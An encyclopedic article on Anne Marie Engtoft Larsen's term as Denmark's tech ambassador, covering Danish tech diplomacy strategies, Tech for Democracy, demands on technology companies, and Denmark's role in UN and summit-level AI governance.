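# Anne Marie Engtoft Larsen as Denmark's tech ambassador and her AI diplomacy, 2020–2026

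## The post of tech ambassador and Engtoft Larsen's six years in it

Anne Marie Engtoft Larsen, who now uses the surname Engtoft Meldgaard, was Denmark's tech ambassador from 2020 to 2026. A tech ambassador is a diplomat accredited to the technology industry and to international talks on technology, rather than to a country. Denmark was the first state to create such a post, in 2017, and Engtoft Larsen was the second person to hold it. The post is central to TechPlomacy, the Danish foreign ministry's name for its technology diplomacy. During her tenure, governments began to negotiate over artificial intelligence (AI) at the United Nations and at the AI summits, a series of international meetings that started at Bletchley Park in England in 2023.

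### Why Denmark created the post

Anders Samuelsen, then the foreign minister, announced the plan in January 2017. He argued that companies like Google, Apple and Microsoft "affect Denmark just as much as entire countries", as The Local reported in *Denmark names first ever digital ambassador for Silicon Valley role* (2017).

He argued at greater length in HuffPost that Denmark could not deal with technology in isolation at home, and that it had something to offer abroad because the European Commission's 2016 index of digital development ranked it first. He also acknowledged that too few Danish companies had gone digital, that the country needed more IT specialists, and that it ran a deficit in online trade. He wanted Danish embassies to feed what they learned into policy at home, on subjects from cyber security and drones to the labour market, health care and transport. He listed AI first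 among the technologies, followed by blockchain, robots and driverless cars, but did not discuss it separately.

The Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs now gives a narrower reason. *Denmark's Tech Diplomacy* says that Denmark acted because technology had become a foreign and security policy issue in its own right. Samuelsen mentioned security in 2017, but as one field among many. He also pointed to the large IT companies opening facilities in Denmark, and presented the post as a way to broaden a priority that had until then belonged to export and investment policy. So the original plan was at least as much about learning and Danish economic interests as about restraining anyone.

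By June 2017 technology diplomacy was one of Denmark's five foreign policy priorities, alongside national security, Brexit, the Arctic, and a group made up of migration, instability and terrorism. Reuters listed them in an interview that Fortune published as *Why Silicon Valley Carries More Weight on the Global Stage* (2017). Reuters also noted that Denmark's 2016 GDP, about $310 billion, fell between the market values of Facebook ($437 billion) and Oracle ($185 billion). This comparison makes the companies look bigger than they are, because GDP is one year's output, while a market value is the price of a whole company, including the profits investors expect from it. But Samuelsen used the same comparison in his own article, and it was clearly part of how the government sold technology diplomacy.

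### Casper Klynge, 2017–2020

On 26 May 2017 the ministry named Casper Klynge, its ambassador to Indonesia, as the first tech ambassador, starting on 1 September. Samuelsen asked him to open a broader dialogue with companies, research institutions, cities, other governments and organisations, both to understand what was happening abroad and to promote Danish interests and values. Klynge would live in Silicon Valley but work worldwide. Before he started, he told Reuters that one key issue would be the use of online platforms by radical individuals and groups.

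Two years into the job, Klynge described it in VentureBeat's *Tech giants small countries and the future of techplomacy* (2019). Part of it was ordinary diplomacy, which meant talking to other governments and sending information home. The new part was building relationships inside companies in both the United States and China. He was about to leave on a trip that included a meeting with Tencent, the Chinese internet group. He argued that disagreeing with the Chinese authorities over surveillance was no reason to stay away, because diplomats have always worked in countries whose governments they disagree with.

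Klynge thought a small state could do little alone. Denmark would "never win the fight with the big tech companies", he said, so it needed more governments at the table and more companies willing to take responsibility. He said his team measured success by the number of participants. That is an awkward measure, because it counts allies and conversations but doesn't show whether any company changed what it did. Asked what had changed in Silicon Valley since he arrived, he answered "not enough", and he attributed most of the change he did see to scandals over election meddling, cyber attacks and leaks of personal data. He thought executives would respond to pressure from governments, the press, civil society and perhaps their own employees. A year earlier in New Delhi, he had also presented TechPlomacy as an institution that could supply some of that pressure, according to Brookings India's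 *Discussion with H.E. Casper Klynge, Denmark's tech ambassador* (2018).

Klynge then went to work for one of the companies. Microsoft (2020) announced on 17 January 2020 that he would become its vice president for European government affairs on 1 March. He said in the announcement that bringing industry and governments closer together had been among the most important work of his career, and that Microsoft's management made it a top priority. In Microsoft's *New crew almost same mission* (2020), which he wrote that June, he added that the job took him back to Brussels, where his career in international relations had begun. Both texts appeared on Microsoft's website, where he was unlikely to complain about his old job. But The Copenhagen Post noted in *Denmark to get new tech ambassador* that he had indicated to the newspaper Politiken that he found it hard to get into meaningful discussions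 with the companies.

### How the office works

The tech ambassador runs a department of Denmark's foreign ministry with offices on California Avenue in Palo Alto and in the ministry's building in Copenhagen. The ministry explains in *Denmark Seeks to Strengthen European Tech Diplomacy and Global Engagement* that it chose Silicon Valley because the area came closest to being the birthplace of the leading technology companies.

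The tech ambassador's team used to have a third site, in Beijing. Klynge had a team there in 2018, and in 2021 Martin Rune Hoxer, who headed Denmark's innovation centre in Shanghai, told FST Government that the ambassador had representatives inside the Danish embassy in Beijing. The Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs still mentions Beijing in its description of the team, but its current contact details cover only Palo Alto and Copenhagen. It is unclear when or why the Beijing presence ended.

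The staff are career diplomats, technology specialists, security professionals and policy experts. Like the staff of any embassy, they speak for their government, in this case to companies, by raising issues, passing on concerns and maintaining relationships. They also work to shape international technology policy through the EU, NATO, the UN and direct partnerships with other governments. Denmark and Australia jointly lead a global network of cyber and tech ambassadors, and more than 30 countries attend the network's annual retreat.

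A job advertisement from the summer of 2026, *Tech Advisor for the Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador in Silicon Valley*, gives a better idea of the office's daily work than its mission statements do. The Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs sought someone to cover online platforms and hyperscalers (the companies that run the largest cloud data centres), focusing on online safety, AI, data centres and Europe's dependence on foreign technology. The adviser would write analyses and diplomatic cables, follow American and European regulation, build industry contacts, and help with visits by Danish ministers. Most of this work is reporting to Copenhagen on what is happening in California and why it matters.

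In the ministry's organisation chart, the department is under the State Secretary for Foreign Policy, alongside the departments for security policy and economic security. Export promotion and investment are in a different branch. This placement matches the ministry's current description of the post more closely than Samuelsen's description in 2017.

### What the ambassador can and cannot do

The ambassador can ask for a meeting, state the government's position, report back and look for allies, but has no power to regulate, fine or inspect a company.

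The tech ambassador depends on companies' goodwill even to get a meeting. An ordinary ambassador goes to a government that has agreed to receive one, under treaties that both states have signed. No company is a party to such a treaty, so a company can decline to talk or can send a junior employee.

Unlike a regulator, a tech ambassador cannot impose penalties on companies. In May 2017, the month Klynge was appointed, France's data protection authority fined Facebook €150,000 over advertisers' access to users' data. The sum was trivial for Facebook, but the fine was binding. In the EU, the European Commission now has the strongest powers over large platforms, as it enforces the Digital Markets Act (on competition) and the Digital Services Act (on illegal content and other risks). The adviser in Palo Alto is there to monitor those laws and has no part in enforcing them. The Danish Ministry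 of Foreign Affairs makes the same distinction in its second tech diplomacy strategy, *Strategy for Denmark's Tech Diplomacy* (2024), which states that setting the rules for technology "remains a political responsibility".

The ambassador's lack of any right to inspect companies matters especially for AI. Klynge told VentureBeat that it is extremely difficult to regulate a technology without some insight into it. He wanted mechanisms that would let lawmakers understand the systems well enough to write sensible rules, though he could only ask for them. He did not want companies to open up their algorithms, and he thought they would gain from such mechanisms too, since bad regulation also hurts them.

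Any leverage the post has comes mostly from the state it represents. Denmark votes on EU legislation, so a company that wants to know where that legislation is heading has some reason to talk to a Danish diplomat. The ambassador therefore has to work through persuasion or through powers that others hold.

### Engtoft Larsen's appointment

The ministry announced Engtoft Larsen as Klynge's successor in August 2020, about half a year after he left. She was 33, and The Copenhagen Post called her the youngest ambassador in Danish history.

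Engtoft Larsen came from outside the foreign service, unlike Klynge, who had been a diplomat with postings in crisis zones such as Afghanistan. From 2017 to 2020 she worked at the World Economic Forum in Geneva, where she led its work on global public goods and the "Fourth Industrial Revolution" (the Forum's label for the spread of AI, robotics and related technologies). *Meet the Ambassador*, from the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes her job there as getting technology companies, governments and civil society to work together on the barriers that keep new technology from spreading responsibly. This is close to the tech ambassador's second task. It is also the multi-stakeholder model, in which companies, civil society and technical experts take part in governance alongside governments.

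Earlier in her career, she spent two years as a political and communication adviser to the Red-Green Alliance, a left-wing party in the Danish parliament, and sat on the board of the Danish Consumer Council, according to the World Economic Forum's *Anne Marie Engtoft Larsen*. She also co-founded a network that pressed for responsible investment by customer-owned pension funds, insurers and energy companies. She had thus worked in partnership with large companies and also made demands on them.

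Jeppe Kofod, the foreign minister who appointed Engtoft Larsen, called for a new strategy and a relaunch, which he described to The Copenhagen Post as "a tech version 2.0". He wanted a more goal-orientated effort to get the technology giants to behave as good citizens of the global community. Denmark should change the digital future according to its own values, he said, "and not the other way around". In 2017 Samuelsen had compared the companies to foreign governments, with which Denmark would agree on some things and disagree on others, whereas Kofod started from the view that their conduct had to change.

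### Timeline of the tenure

- August 2020: The ministry announces her appointment. On 25 August the Danish embassy in Beijing introduces her as an ambassador who will also work in China, ScandAsia (2020) reports.
- October 2020: She takes up the post, going by the date that Hoxer gave to FST Government.
- 2 February 2021: Kofod launches the 2021 strategy for tech diplomacy, a date that the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs records in *TechPlomacy in the news*. Later that year Denmark starts Tech for Democracy, an initiative of governments, companies and civil society.
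- July 2022: The EU's member states launch EU digital diplomacy, a coordinated foreign policy on technology.
- 8 February 2024: She addresses the Danish parliament's committee on digitalisation and IT. A week later the foreign minister, Lars Løkke Rasmussen, sends the committee her speaking notes (Rasmussen (2024), in *DIU Alm.del*).
- Spring 2024: The ministry publishes the 2024 strategy, which gives priority to AI and quantum technology.
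- By May 2025: Ditte Bjerregaard, until then her deputy, is serving as acting tech ambassador.
- 2026: Susanne Kovács's documentary about her tenure comes out, a film of 93 minutes that the Danish Film Institute lists as *Techplomacy*.
- August 2026: She leaves the ministry and joins Sparrow Quantum.

Engtoft Larsen did not run the office for all six years. In 2025 Ditte Bjerregaard was acting tech ambassador, according to biographies from the OECD (*Ditte Bjerregaard*) and the Austrian security conference IDSF (*Ditte Bjerregaard*). Neither gives the length of the acting period or the reason for it. Engtoft Larsen had returned as head of the department by the summer of 2026. Denmark's tech diplomacy during the acting period is therefore not automatically Engtoft Larsen's work.

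### Departure and succession

On 5 August 2026 the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs still listed Engtoft Larsen as head of the TechPlomacy department, but its chart of 21 August named Louise Lund Henneberg as acting head. By then Engtoft Larsen had become chief commercial officer of Sparrow Quantum, a Danish company with roots in research at the Niels Bohr Institute. The company works on quantum photonics, the use of light to carry information in quantum computers. She had been there three weeks when Computerworld interviewed her for *Hun har en vigtig besked til alle danske CIO'er* (2026) on 7 September.

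Both tech ambassadors have left for technology companies. Klynge joined Microsoft, one of the giants he had to deal with on Denmark's behalf, while Engtoft Larsen went into quantum technology, a field where her office was active. Quantum technology was a priority of the 2024 strategy, and Bjerregaard, as deputy, had worked on the government's quantum strategy and on setting up an International Quantum Hub in the ministry.

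Henneberg is a career diplomat who led the quantum hub and then became acting deputy director of the tech ambassador's office, according to V2 Security's *Louise Lund Henneberg*. The office has kept running under her. It advertised the adviser's job in Palo Alto with a deadline of 14 September 2026 and listed Marie Dørup Olesen, the deputy tech ambassador, as the contact. As of early December 2026, the ministry does not appear to have publicly announced a permanent successor or said when it plans to appoint one.

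## The 2021 change of course and the demands on technology companies

Engtoft Larsen took over a post whose basic idea was already in doubt. Denmark had treated the largest technology companies as something close to states. The Danish Institute for International Studies (DIIS) argued that this had failed because the companies did not want diplomatic relations. It made this case in *Denmark's 'techplomacy' efforts should confront inequalities*, a policy brief published after the 2021 strategy. In its view, the lack of access to company leaders had damaged Denmark's ambitions. The brief gives no examples, such as which companies turned Klynge down or how senior the people he met were, so it's hard to tell how bad his access was.

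Klynge's own account is a bit different. He agreed that the job was hard, telling Adam Satariano of The New York Times that it might be his toughest foreign posting, after Afghanistan and Kosovo. But in his account, companies did talk to him, though the conversations changed little. He told VentureBeat in 2019 that the words "governance" and "regulation" caused less nausea among executives and investors than they had two years earlier. In *Diplomacy in the Digital Age*, Klynge, Ekman and Waedegaard (2020) also blamed the tools of diplomacy, describing a "diplomatic deficit" in which fast-moving technology and powerful companies strain states' existing diplomatic services. Both accounts can be true, since a company can hold many meetings through its policy staff while its executives stay away.

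Engtoft Larsen's view was closer to Klynge's. In *Updating diplomacy*, an essay for her office's website, she wrote that access to headquarters makes a difference, but that reaching the right level takes time and effort. She thought this was worth it for the times when a government needs to solve a specific problem involving a large technology company. She also found the industry genuinely interested in governments' concerns, and the companies as different from one another as countries are.

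### The 2021 strategy

Digital Watch's *Denmark's Tech Diplomacy Strategy* (2021) summarises the three themes of the strategy that Kofod launched in February 2021. Under responsibility, Denmark wanted companies to develop and use technology responsibly, in proportion to their size and impact. Under democracy, it wanted global digital rules based on democratic values and human rights, and more say over technology for citizens and parliaments. Under security, it wanted to work with allies, including by pushing NATO to treat technology as a critical factor, and to build resilience against cyber attacks and manipulated information. The ministry also planned a tech council to advise the ambassador.

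Denmark's tone was harsher in 2021 than in 2017. The launch statement, in ScandAsia's *Denmark launches new strategy for 'TechPlomacy'*, mentions the "darker sides of tech" and aims for the same rights, laws and principles to apply online as offline. Kofod wrote in the strategy that the balance of power had tipped, according to Tech Policy Press' *A conversation with Denmark's tech ambassador*. DIIS approved of the more critical tone and noted that the word TechPlomacy had become less prominent.

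Much of this change came before both Kofod's strategy and Engtoft Larsen's appointment. In 2018, Klynge still compared the companies to foreign governments, as Samuelsen had, in The Washington Diplomat's *Denmark's first-ever ambassador to Silicon Valley tackles promise and pitfalls*. But after it emerged that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested the data of millions of Facebook users, he said in Monocle's *Diplomacy* that his role was to hold the industry more accountable. By 2019 he was saying that the honeymoon was over. (Once he worked for Microsoft, he described his old job as boosting "dialogue and understanding", so his account depended somewhat on his employer.) The 2021 strategy made the position Klynge had already taken as ambassador into written policy.

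The new element was a set of 21 key performance indicators (KPIs) that the ministry published for its own work. Engtoft Larsen wrote that they were meant to show the Danish population, and others, the difference that tech diplomacy sought to make. Compared with Klynge's counting of participants, this was a real step towards accountability, at least on paper.

### What Denmark asked of the companies

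The clearest list of demands is in the strategy that followed in 2024, the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Responsible Technological Future for Denmark and the World* (2024). In its chapter on the industry, the ministry wrote that making companies take greater social responsibility would remain a priority, and that they must do better on these points:

- **Children:** protect children and young people online.
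- **Disinformation:** take responsibility for countering false and misleading information on their platforms, and support an informed democratic conversation.
- **Privacy:** uphold privacy protection and consumer rights.
- **Algorithms:** be more open about "black-box" algorithms, whose workings outsiders cannot see, and about the data that these algorithms rely on.

The ministry stated each demand in a phrase or so, without saying what a company would have to do to satisfy it or by when. Openness about algorithms, for instance, could mean explaining how a platform ranks posts, giving researchers data, or letting an authority inspect a system. A company could claim to have met the demand by doing the easiest of these. The ministry would presumably answer that the detail belongs in legislation, since it describes the dialogue with companies as a complement to Danish and European law.

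The same chapter ranks the world's 30 largest technology companies by market value in February 2024. By my count, 22 were American and three were European: ASML, SAP and Arm. This helps explain why only one of the chapter's three lines of work is about dialogue with the global industry. The other two are about promoting Europe as a technological leader and Danish strengths abroad, so Denmark was trying to depend less on foreign companies while also asking them to behave better.

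### Tech for Democracy and the Copenhagen Pledge

Tech for Democracy was Denmark's largest attempt to turn its demands into shared commitments. The ministry opened it in November 2021 with preparatory "Days of Action" and a virtual conference on the 18th, according to *Tech for Democracy*, from the Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador. The initiative was Denmark's main contribution to the Summit for Democracy, a meeting of governments convened by the United States. A "Year of Action" followed, in which participants were supposed to produce concrete solutions.

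The conference launched the Copenhagen Pledge, a commitment to make digital technologies work for, not against, democracy and human rights. More than 150 organisations had signed by autumn 2022, including Google, Microsoft and Twitter. The total later reached 202, according to *Tech for Democracy*, a study by Fejerskov, Pejstrup and Tjalve that DIIS carried out with the ministry. The study counts 98 civil society organisations, 65 companies and other private organisations, 33 national governments and 13 academic institutions. These figures add up to 209, and the study doesn't explain the difference. Denmark and the United States had 24 signatories each, and Ghana had 14.

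Signing meant filling in a questionnaire. Signatories chose as many as they liked of six commitments, whose full text is in WACC's *The Copenhagen Pledge* (2022):

1. Apply democratic values and a human rights-based approach when designing and using technology.
2. Share best practices and work together on solutions.
3. Develop digital public goods that support civic participation.
4. Support technology made by and for civil society, to help protect against human rights abuses.
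5. Improve civil society's digital skills and safety.
6. Use technology to narrow digital divides.

When they described how they planned to do it, 80 percent selected sharing best practices, the most popular choice, and 58 percent selected digital public goods. Only three signatories explicitly pledged funding as a key part of their plans.

In the Bertelsmann Foundation's *Democracy Needs Tech Support*, Engtoft Larsen said the pledge contained "quite strong language", including on election integrity. I think this is too generous. The pledge mentions elections only once, in a passage about the signatories' concerns, and not in any of its six commitments. It also gives companies no duties beyond those it gives charities and governments. In TechTarget's *Tech for democracy gains traction but may pay lip service*, the industry analyst Vernon Keenan complained that the pledge refers to shared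 democratic values without saying what they are. The companies' own announcements were no more specific. GitHub's *Why we signed the Copenhagen Pledge on Tech for Democracy* (2022) describes signing as a commitment to work with like-minded organisations, governments and civil society.

Companies did not have to prove they were following through on the pledge, as Holger Mueller, another analyst, pointed out to TechTarget. Fejerskov and colleagues found "limited efforts" to uphold it or to hold signatories accountable through monitoring, and concluded that its impact was "yet to be seen". They recommended that Denmark start holding signatories to account. Their criticism carries some weight because their study is otherwise friendly to the initiative. They based the study on the questionnaires, internal documents and more than thirty interviews, but did not intend it as a formal evaluation.

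### The action coalitions and the Digital Democracy Initiative

The practical work took place in ten action coalitions, groups of governments, companies and civil society organisations that each took on one problem. Most of what they produced was knowledge and guidance:

- A coalition on civic engagement in AI design drafted guidance on including civil society and affected communities when assessing what an AI system does to human rights.
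- One on the future of the web surveyed more than 7,000 civil society organisations in over 100 countries.
- One led by DanChurchAid, a Danish aid organisation, reported on online abuse of women who defend human rights and recommended that companies hire moderators who know the local language and culture.

This work may well be useful, but a company can take part in all of it without changing a product.

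Fejerskov and colleagues found that some companies were deeply involved and others only superficially, and that few set aside resources. Many participants struggled to reach the industry, which suggests that the access problem from Klynge's time persisted. The researchers credited the tech ambassador's networks with bringing together people whom other agencies could not have, but they also reported criticism that her office was sometimes too close to the industry. They described a dilemma: the more readily companies agree with a proposed change, the less radical it probably is. This seems right to me, since a pledge that Google, Microsoft and Twitter could all sign was unlikely to threaten their business models.

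Tech for Democracy also led to the Digital Democracy Initiative, which Denmark launched with the EU and for which the Danish government set aside DKK 300 million (about €40 million) for 2023–2026. According to the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the money helps civil society in developing countries and crisis regions use technology to work for democracy and human rights, including by countering online violence against women, protecting climate activists and handling new technologies such as AI. The initiative is a more tangible commitment than the pledge because it has a budget, but it supports people who use technology or suffer from its misuse and places no direct demands on companies.

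### Testing the indicators

The ministry reported on its 21 indicators after the strategy period ended. The Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador lists eight of them in *Responsibility*, seven in *Democracy* and the other six in *Security*. Most describe what diplomats did, such as having "contributed" to a policy, "established" a dialogue or "brought together" a group of countries. This is understandable, since the office controls its own meetings but not companies such as Google. But it means that Denmark could meet most of its targets without any company behaving differently.

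One target was to establish a dialogue with ten responsible European technology companies and develop a European tech alliance. It measured activity rather than outcomes, and the office reported little even of that. The office's *KPI 11* states that tech diplomacy "has initiated dialogue" with leading companies across Europe, but gives no number or names and no sign of an alliance. It then refers readers to the 2024 strategy, where the ministry promises to convene leading European technology companies, so the target had in effect become a plan for the next period.

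Another indicator called for a partnership with NGOs, companies and like-minded countries to monitor digitally driven violence, including potential genocide. This also measures activity, though with a more demanding purpose. None of the action coalitions focused on monitoring potential genocide, and the office conceded in *KPI 12* that Denmark had not had the impact it envisioned. I give the ministry credit for publishing this, as it could easily have reported only the other coalitions.

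The indicator that asks most directly for a change in what companies do is the third. It set a target of concrete changes in conduct by major technology companies in at least five cases that Danish authorities had raised. The Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador's *KPI 3* describes three:

- **Google:** the office worked with the company to establish Greenlandic and Faroese as languages in the Google Play Store, which helps local developers.
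- **TikTok:** the office put the company in contact with Danish stakeholders to limit the spread of footage of a Danish football star's heart attack, which TikTok's algorithm had been recommending to users.
- **Apple:** the office helped to speed up approval of CoronaPas, the Danish government's Covid-19 app, for the App Store.

These are the best documented results of the demands on companies, and they have some value. Google's is the most lasting. The TikTok case concerns what an algorithm shows people, but the office reports only the contact it arranged, not what TikTok then did. Apple reviewed an app faster, which is more a favour to a government than a change in conduct. All three look like the troubleshooting that Engtoft Larsen had in mind when she wrote about the value of headquarters access. None brought better privacy protection or more openness about how an algorithm works. The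 account comes only from the office, without confirmation from the companies. It is also two cases short of the target, unless there were others that the office did not publish.

Denmark's work on Ukraine may have mattered more. After Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, the ministry and International Media Support, a Danish organisation that assists journalists, held closed-door meetings between the Ukrainian government, Ukrainian civil society and large technology companies. Engtoft Larsen told the Bertelsmann Foundation that the meetings had created direct operational links, so Ukrainians could get disinformation taken down by contacting headquarters in California instead of flagging it through the usual channels. If this worked as she described, platforms changed how they handled reports of disinformation, an issue central to Denmark's demands. The evidence is weak, though.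 Fejerskov and colleagues mention "concrete measures" on monitoring platforms and amplifying credible voices, but they don't name a company or count removals, and the office's *KPI 19* records only that the meetings took place.

The office also reports in *KPI 2* that it contributed insights to the EU's Digital Services Act and Digital Markets Act. But many governments and EU institutions shaped those laws, and the office does not identify a provision that exists because of its input.

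### The advice to concentrate on inequality

DIIS had proposed a quite different approach in its policy brief. It wanted Denmark's tech diplomacy to have a single priority, the inequalities that new technology makes worse. Its examples included facial recognition that fails more often for people of colour, software that marks down women's job applications, and automated welfare systems that punish poor parents. DIIS recommended that Denmark stop trying to change companies by talking to their leaders and instead use the ministry's existing development programmes and its partnerships with UN organisations, which hold large amounts of data on vulnerable people. It also recommended paying for research and investigative journalism that document the harm, as material for negotiating regulation. DIIS thought Denmark should drop aims beyond its reach, such as cyber regulation and deterrence, and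 care less about commercial interests.

The ministry mostly did the opposite of what DIIS wanted. Inequality is not among the four priority areas of its 2024 strategy, although the ministry wants to narrow the digital divide between people with and without access to technology. It kept the dialogue with Silicon Valley at the centre and expanded its cyber diplomacy, with dialogues planned with Britain, Ukraine and the United States. The office wrote in *KPI 4* that diplomatic and commercial interests are "two sides of the same coin", and listed among its results that Atom Computing, a quantum computing company, opened European offices in Copenhagen after meeting the Danish digital minister. The Digital Democracy Initiative comes closest to what DIIS wanted, because it directs development money to civil society and vulnerable groups.

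I think DIIS was right about Denmark's reach. Three modest cases and an unverified arrangement for Ukraine are a small result for a strategy that set out to make the industry meet its responsibilities. Its alternative is less convincing as a single priority, because companies that Denmark cannot command also make biased hiring software, and DIIS itself called the task monumental. The advice to leave cyber security alone also looked worse once Russia was using cyber attacks in its war against Ukraine. The brief's more useful advice was to pick something narrow enough to achieve. In 2024 the ministry instead replaced the 21 numbered indicators with broader descriptions of planned activities, which makes it harder to check whether its demands on companies have worked.

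## AI at the United Nations and the AI summits

Most of the 2024 strategy's promises on AI, like the rest of the strategy, are intentions that outsiders can't easily check. In it, the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs said it would pursue Danish priorities on AI in international forums and in talks with the leading AI companies, to build cooperation on "norms, rules and standards". It wanted to address the short- and long-term systemic risks of AI and create incentives for using the technology well. It would work with other ministries to strengthen the EU's global influence, and it would publicise how Denmark uses AI in areas such as health and welfare. It would also hire an AI specialist to explain the technology and what it means for foreign and security policy.

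The ministry did not explain which risks it counted as systemic. Its examples were threats to cybersecurity and the growing difficulty of telling true from false online, including disinformation that AI tailors to individuals. These are short-term risks, and it gave no examples of long-term ones. In May 2024, Danish diplomats had the task of promoting a policy that the government had not yet completed. The ministry said it would build on the government's "coming strategic efforts" on AI.

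It is unclear whether the ministry ever hired the promised AI specialist. It advertised for an adviser in 2026, but that job was much broader. The strategy ranked its two priorities, AI and quantum technology, equally, but quantum technology got a larger institution, a hub with its own specialist.

There is also little evidence of what came of the talks with AI companies. The ministry now lists AI governance among the topics its tech diplomats work on daily, but it names no company or result. The Tony Blair Institute's *A Leaders' Guide to Building a Tech-Forward Foreign Policy* (2022) reports that Engtoft Larsen indicated she found it easier than Klynge had to get meetings with senior technology leaders. But that was in March 2022, before ChatGPT was released, so it reveals little about her access to the companies that matter most for AI.

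### Why Denmark works through the EU

Jovan Kurbalija, a former diplomat who directs the non-profit DiploFoundation, doubts that a post like Denmark's can achieve much on AI policy. Denmark "cannot negotiate AI rules with the tech companies", he told Euronews Next in 2024, because that is the EU's responsibility. He said cybersecurity was an exception because the Lisbon Treaty leaves countries free to make their own laws on it. He may have overstated this, since the treaty's exception is for national security and the EU also legislates on cybersecurity.

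Kurbalija is right about binding rules, because the EU's AI Act applies across the single market and Denmark can't offer a company different terms. The ministry did not claim otherwise. It wrote that Denmark has the greatest influence through "strong and well-coordinated EU participation", and it planned to work for a single European position on global frameworks for AI and quantum technology. His objection is therefore stronger against the original idea of treating companies like states than against the 2024 strategy.

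The harder problem for Denmark is that its presence in California is no longer unusual. A 2023 DiploFoundation study found that 63 countries were represented in Silicon Valley, including 24 of the EU's 27 members. The EU also has an office in San Francisco, which Denmark helped bring about.

That office was part of EU digital diplomacy, which the member states launched through Council conclusions in July 2022. Further conclusions in 2023 called for a stronger and more strategic policy. The Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes Denmark as a driving force behind this work and still advertises the support of 27 member states. That support is unremarkable, because governments adopt Council conclusions by consensus.

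It is still plausible, because few EU members had as much experience of tech diplomacy to offer as Denmark. The Tony Blair Institute found only 19 countries with an active tech ambassador or similar diplomat in 2022, and only nine with a dedicated strategy for technology in foreign policy. It put Denmark's strategy in its most mature category, along with Australia's and Switzerland's.

Denmark also had practical reasons to work through others. With 16 tech diplomacy staff, it could keep up relationships in California but needed partners almost everywhere else. The Tony Blair Institute counted eight staff in Denmark's Silicon Valley office, seven in Copenhagen and one in Beijing. China had around 140 technology diplomats in more than 50 countries, and the United States had over 150 cyber-policy officers. The institute thought a dedicated ambassador could give a small country better access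 to technology leaders, while a network of specialists covers more ground but takes more resources.

Denmark worked mainly through the EU. It also used the network of cyber and tech ambassadors that it led with Australia, which extended beyond Europe. The network cannot commit its members to anything, so it is better suited to sharing information and lining up allies than to settling rules for AI.

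The ministry also planned partnerships with a few countries outside the West, naming Brazil, India and Kenya, and short fellowships in Silicon Valley for officials from partner countries. Alongside these plans, it included a 2022 Ipsos survey in which 78 percent of respondents in China and 71 percent in India agreed that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 35 percent in the United States and 31 percent in France. If Denmark wanted these countries' support on AI, it had to discuss the technology's benefits as well as its risks.

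### The Global Digital Compact

The first big test of the EU route was the Global Digital Compact, which governments adopted at the UN in September 2024. Engtoft Larsen had told Euronews Next that it would become the "north star" for diplomats in her field. The ministry named four aims for the agreement in its 2024 strategy, and all four have a counterpart in the adopted text:

| Danish aim | What governments agreed |
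|---|---|
| Human rights | To respect, protect and promote human rights online, and to refrain from internet shutdowns |
| Multi-stakeholder model | That internet governance must remain global and multi-stakeholder |
| Digital equality | To close all digital divides, including by connecting schools to the internet |
| Credible information | To call on platforms to be more open about content moderation and recommendation algorithms |

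This is a good result for Denmark but weak evidence of Danish influence. The whole EU and many other governments wanted the same things, and the aims were so broad that almost any agreement acceptable to European governments would have met them. The Compact is also not legally binding, so a government that shuts down the internet before an election breaks its commitment but faces no penalty under the Compact.

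Sweden and Zambia led the negotiations on the Compact, which shows that a small EU state could do more at the UN than contribute to a common European position. Denmark had no comparable formal role in those talks.

The Compact went further on AI than Denmark's published aims. The ministry had asked that AI help with education, health, poverty and climate change, and that the agreement set a common direction for new technologies. Governments also agreed to create two new UN bodies, an international scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance, neither of which the ministry had proposed in its strategy. But it had promised to work, mainly through the EU, for ambitious follow-up once the Compact was in place.

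### The scientific panel, the global dialogue and the 2025 review

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly settled how the two bodies would work. The panel's 40 experts assess the evidence on AI's risks, opportunities and effects. They serve in a personal capacity, so a Danish member would not represent Denmark. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026, with the United States voting against.

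The global dialogue gives governments a more direct way to take part. Its first meeting opened on 6 July 2026, according to Davison's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). It brought governments together with technology companies, academics, civil society and technical experts. This is close to the multi-stakeholder model Denmark had asked for, though attending gives participants much less influence than a share in decisions would. The dialogue can't make binding rules, and governments and companies still disagree about what the risks are, which safeguards AI needs and who should set them, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026).

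Engtoft Larsen was close to leaving by then, and it is unclear whether she or her office had any part in the meeting. Denmark's elected seat on the Security Council in 2025 and 2026 allowed it to speak on AI at the UN without going through the EU. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), AI was also a subject there during the General Assembly's high-level week in September 2026. She had left the ministry a month earlier.

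How the new bodies develop will depend partly on the UN's next Secretary-General. António Guterres, who made AI one of his main causes, is stepping down after ten years in the post. In *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) consider the choice of his successor critical for AI governance.

Denmark had also named the 20-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society a priority. The original summit, held in 2003 and 2005, tried to narrow the gap between countries with and without digital technology. It led to the Internet Governance Forum, an annual UN meeting open to companies, civil society and technical experts. Denmark wanted the review to secure this kind of cooperation. In December 2025 the General Assembly made the forum permanent, so it no longer depends on governments renewing its mandate every ten years.

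This may help the multi-stakeholder model more than anything in the Compact, because it protects an institution that already exists. But it concerns the internet much more than AI, and Denmark again shared the position with the rest of the EU.

### Denmark at the AI summits

Denmark was absent from the first two AI summits and endorsed the declarations of the next two.

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) does not list Denmark among the confirmed attendees of the November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, though it lists six other EU states: France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain. Nor is Denmark among the 28 countries represented in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The lists don't show whether Britain invited Denmark, but space was short. UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’*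 (2023) reports that Matt Clifford, one of the organisers, had said there would be about 100 attendees, including company heads and academics. With 21 of the 27 EU members missing, Denmark's absence was hardly a snub, but it does show that having the world's first tech ambassador did not earn the country a place.

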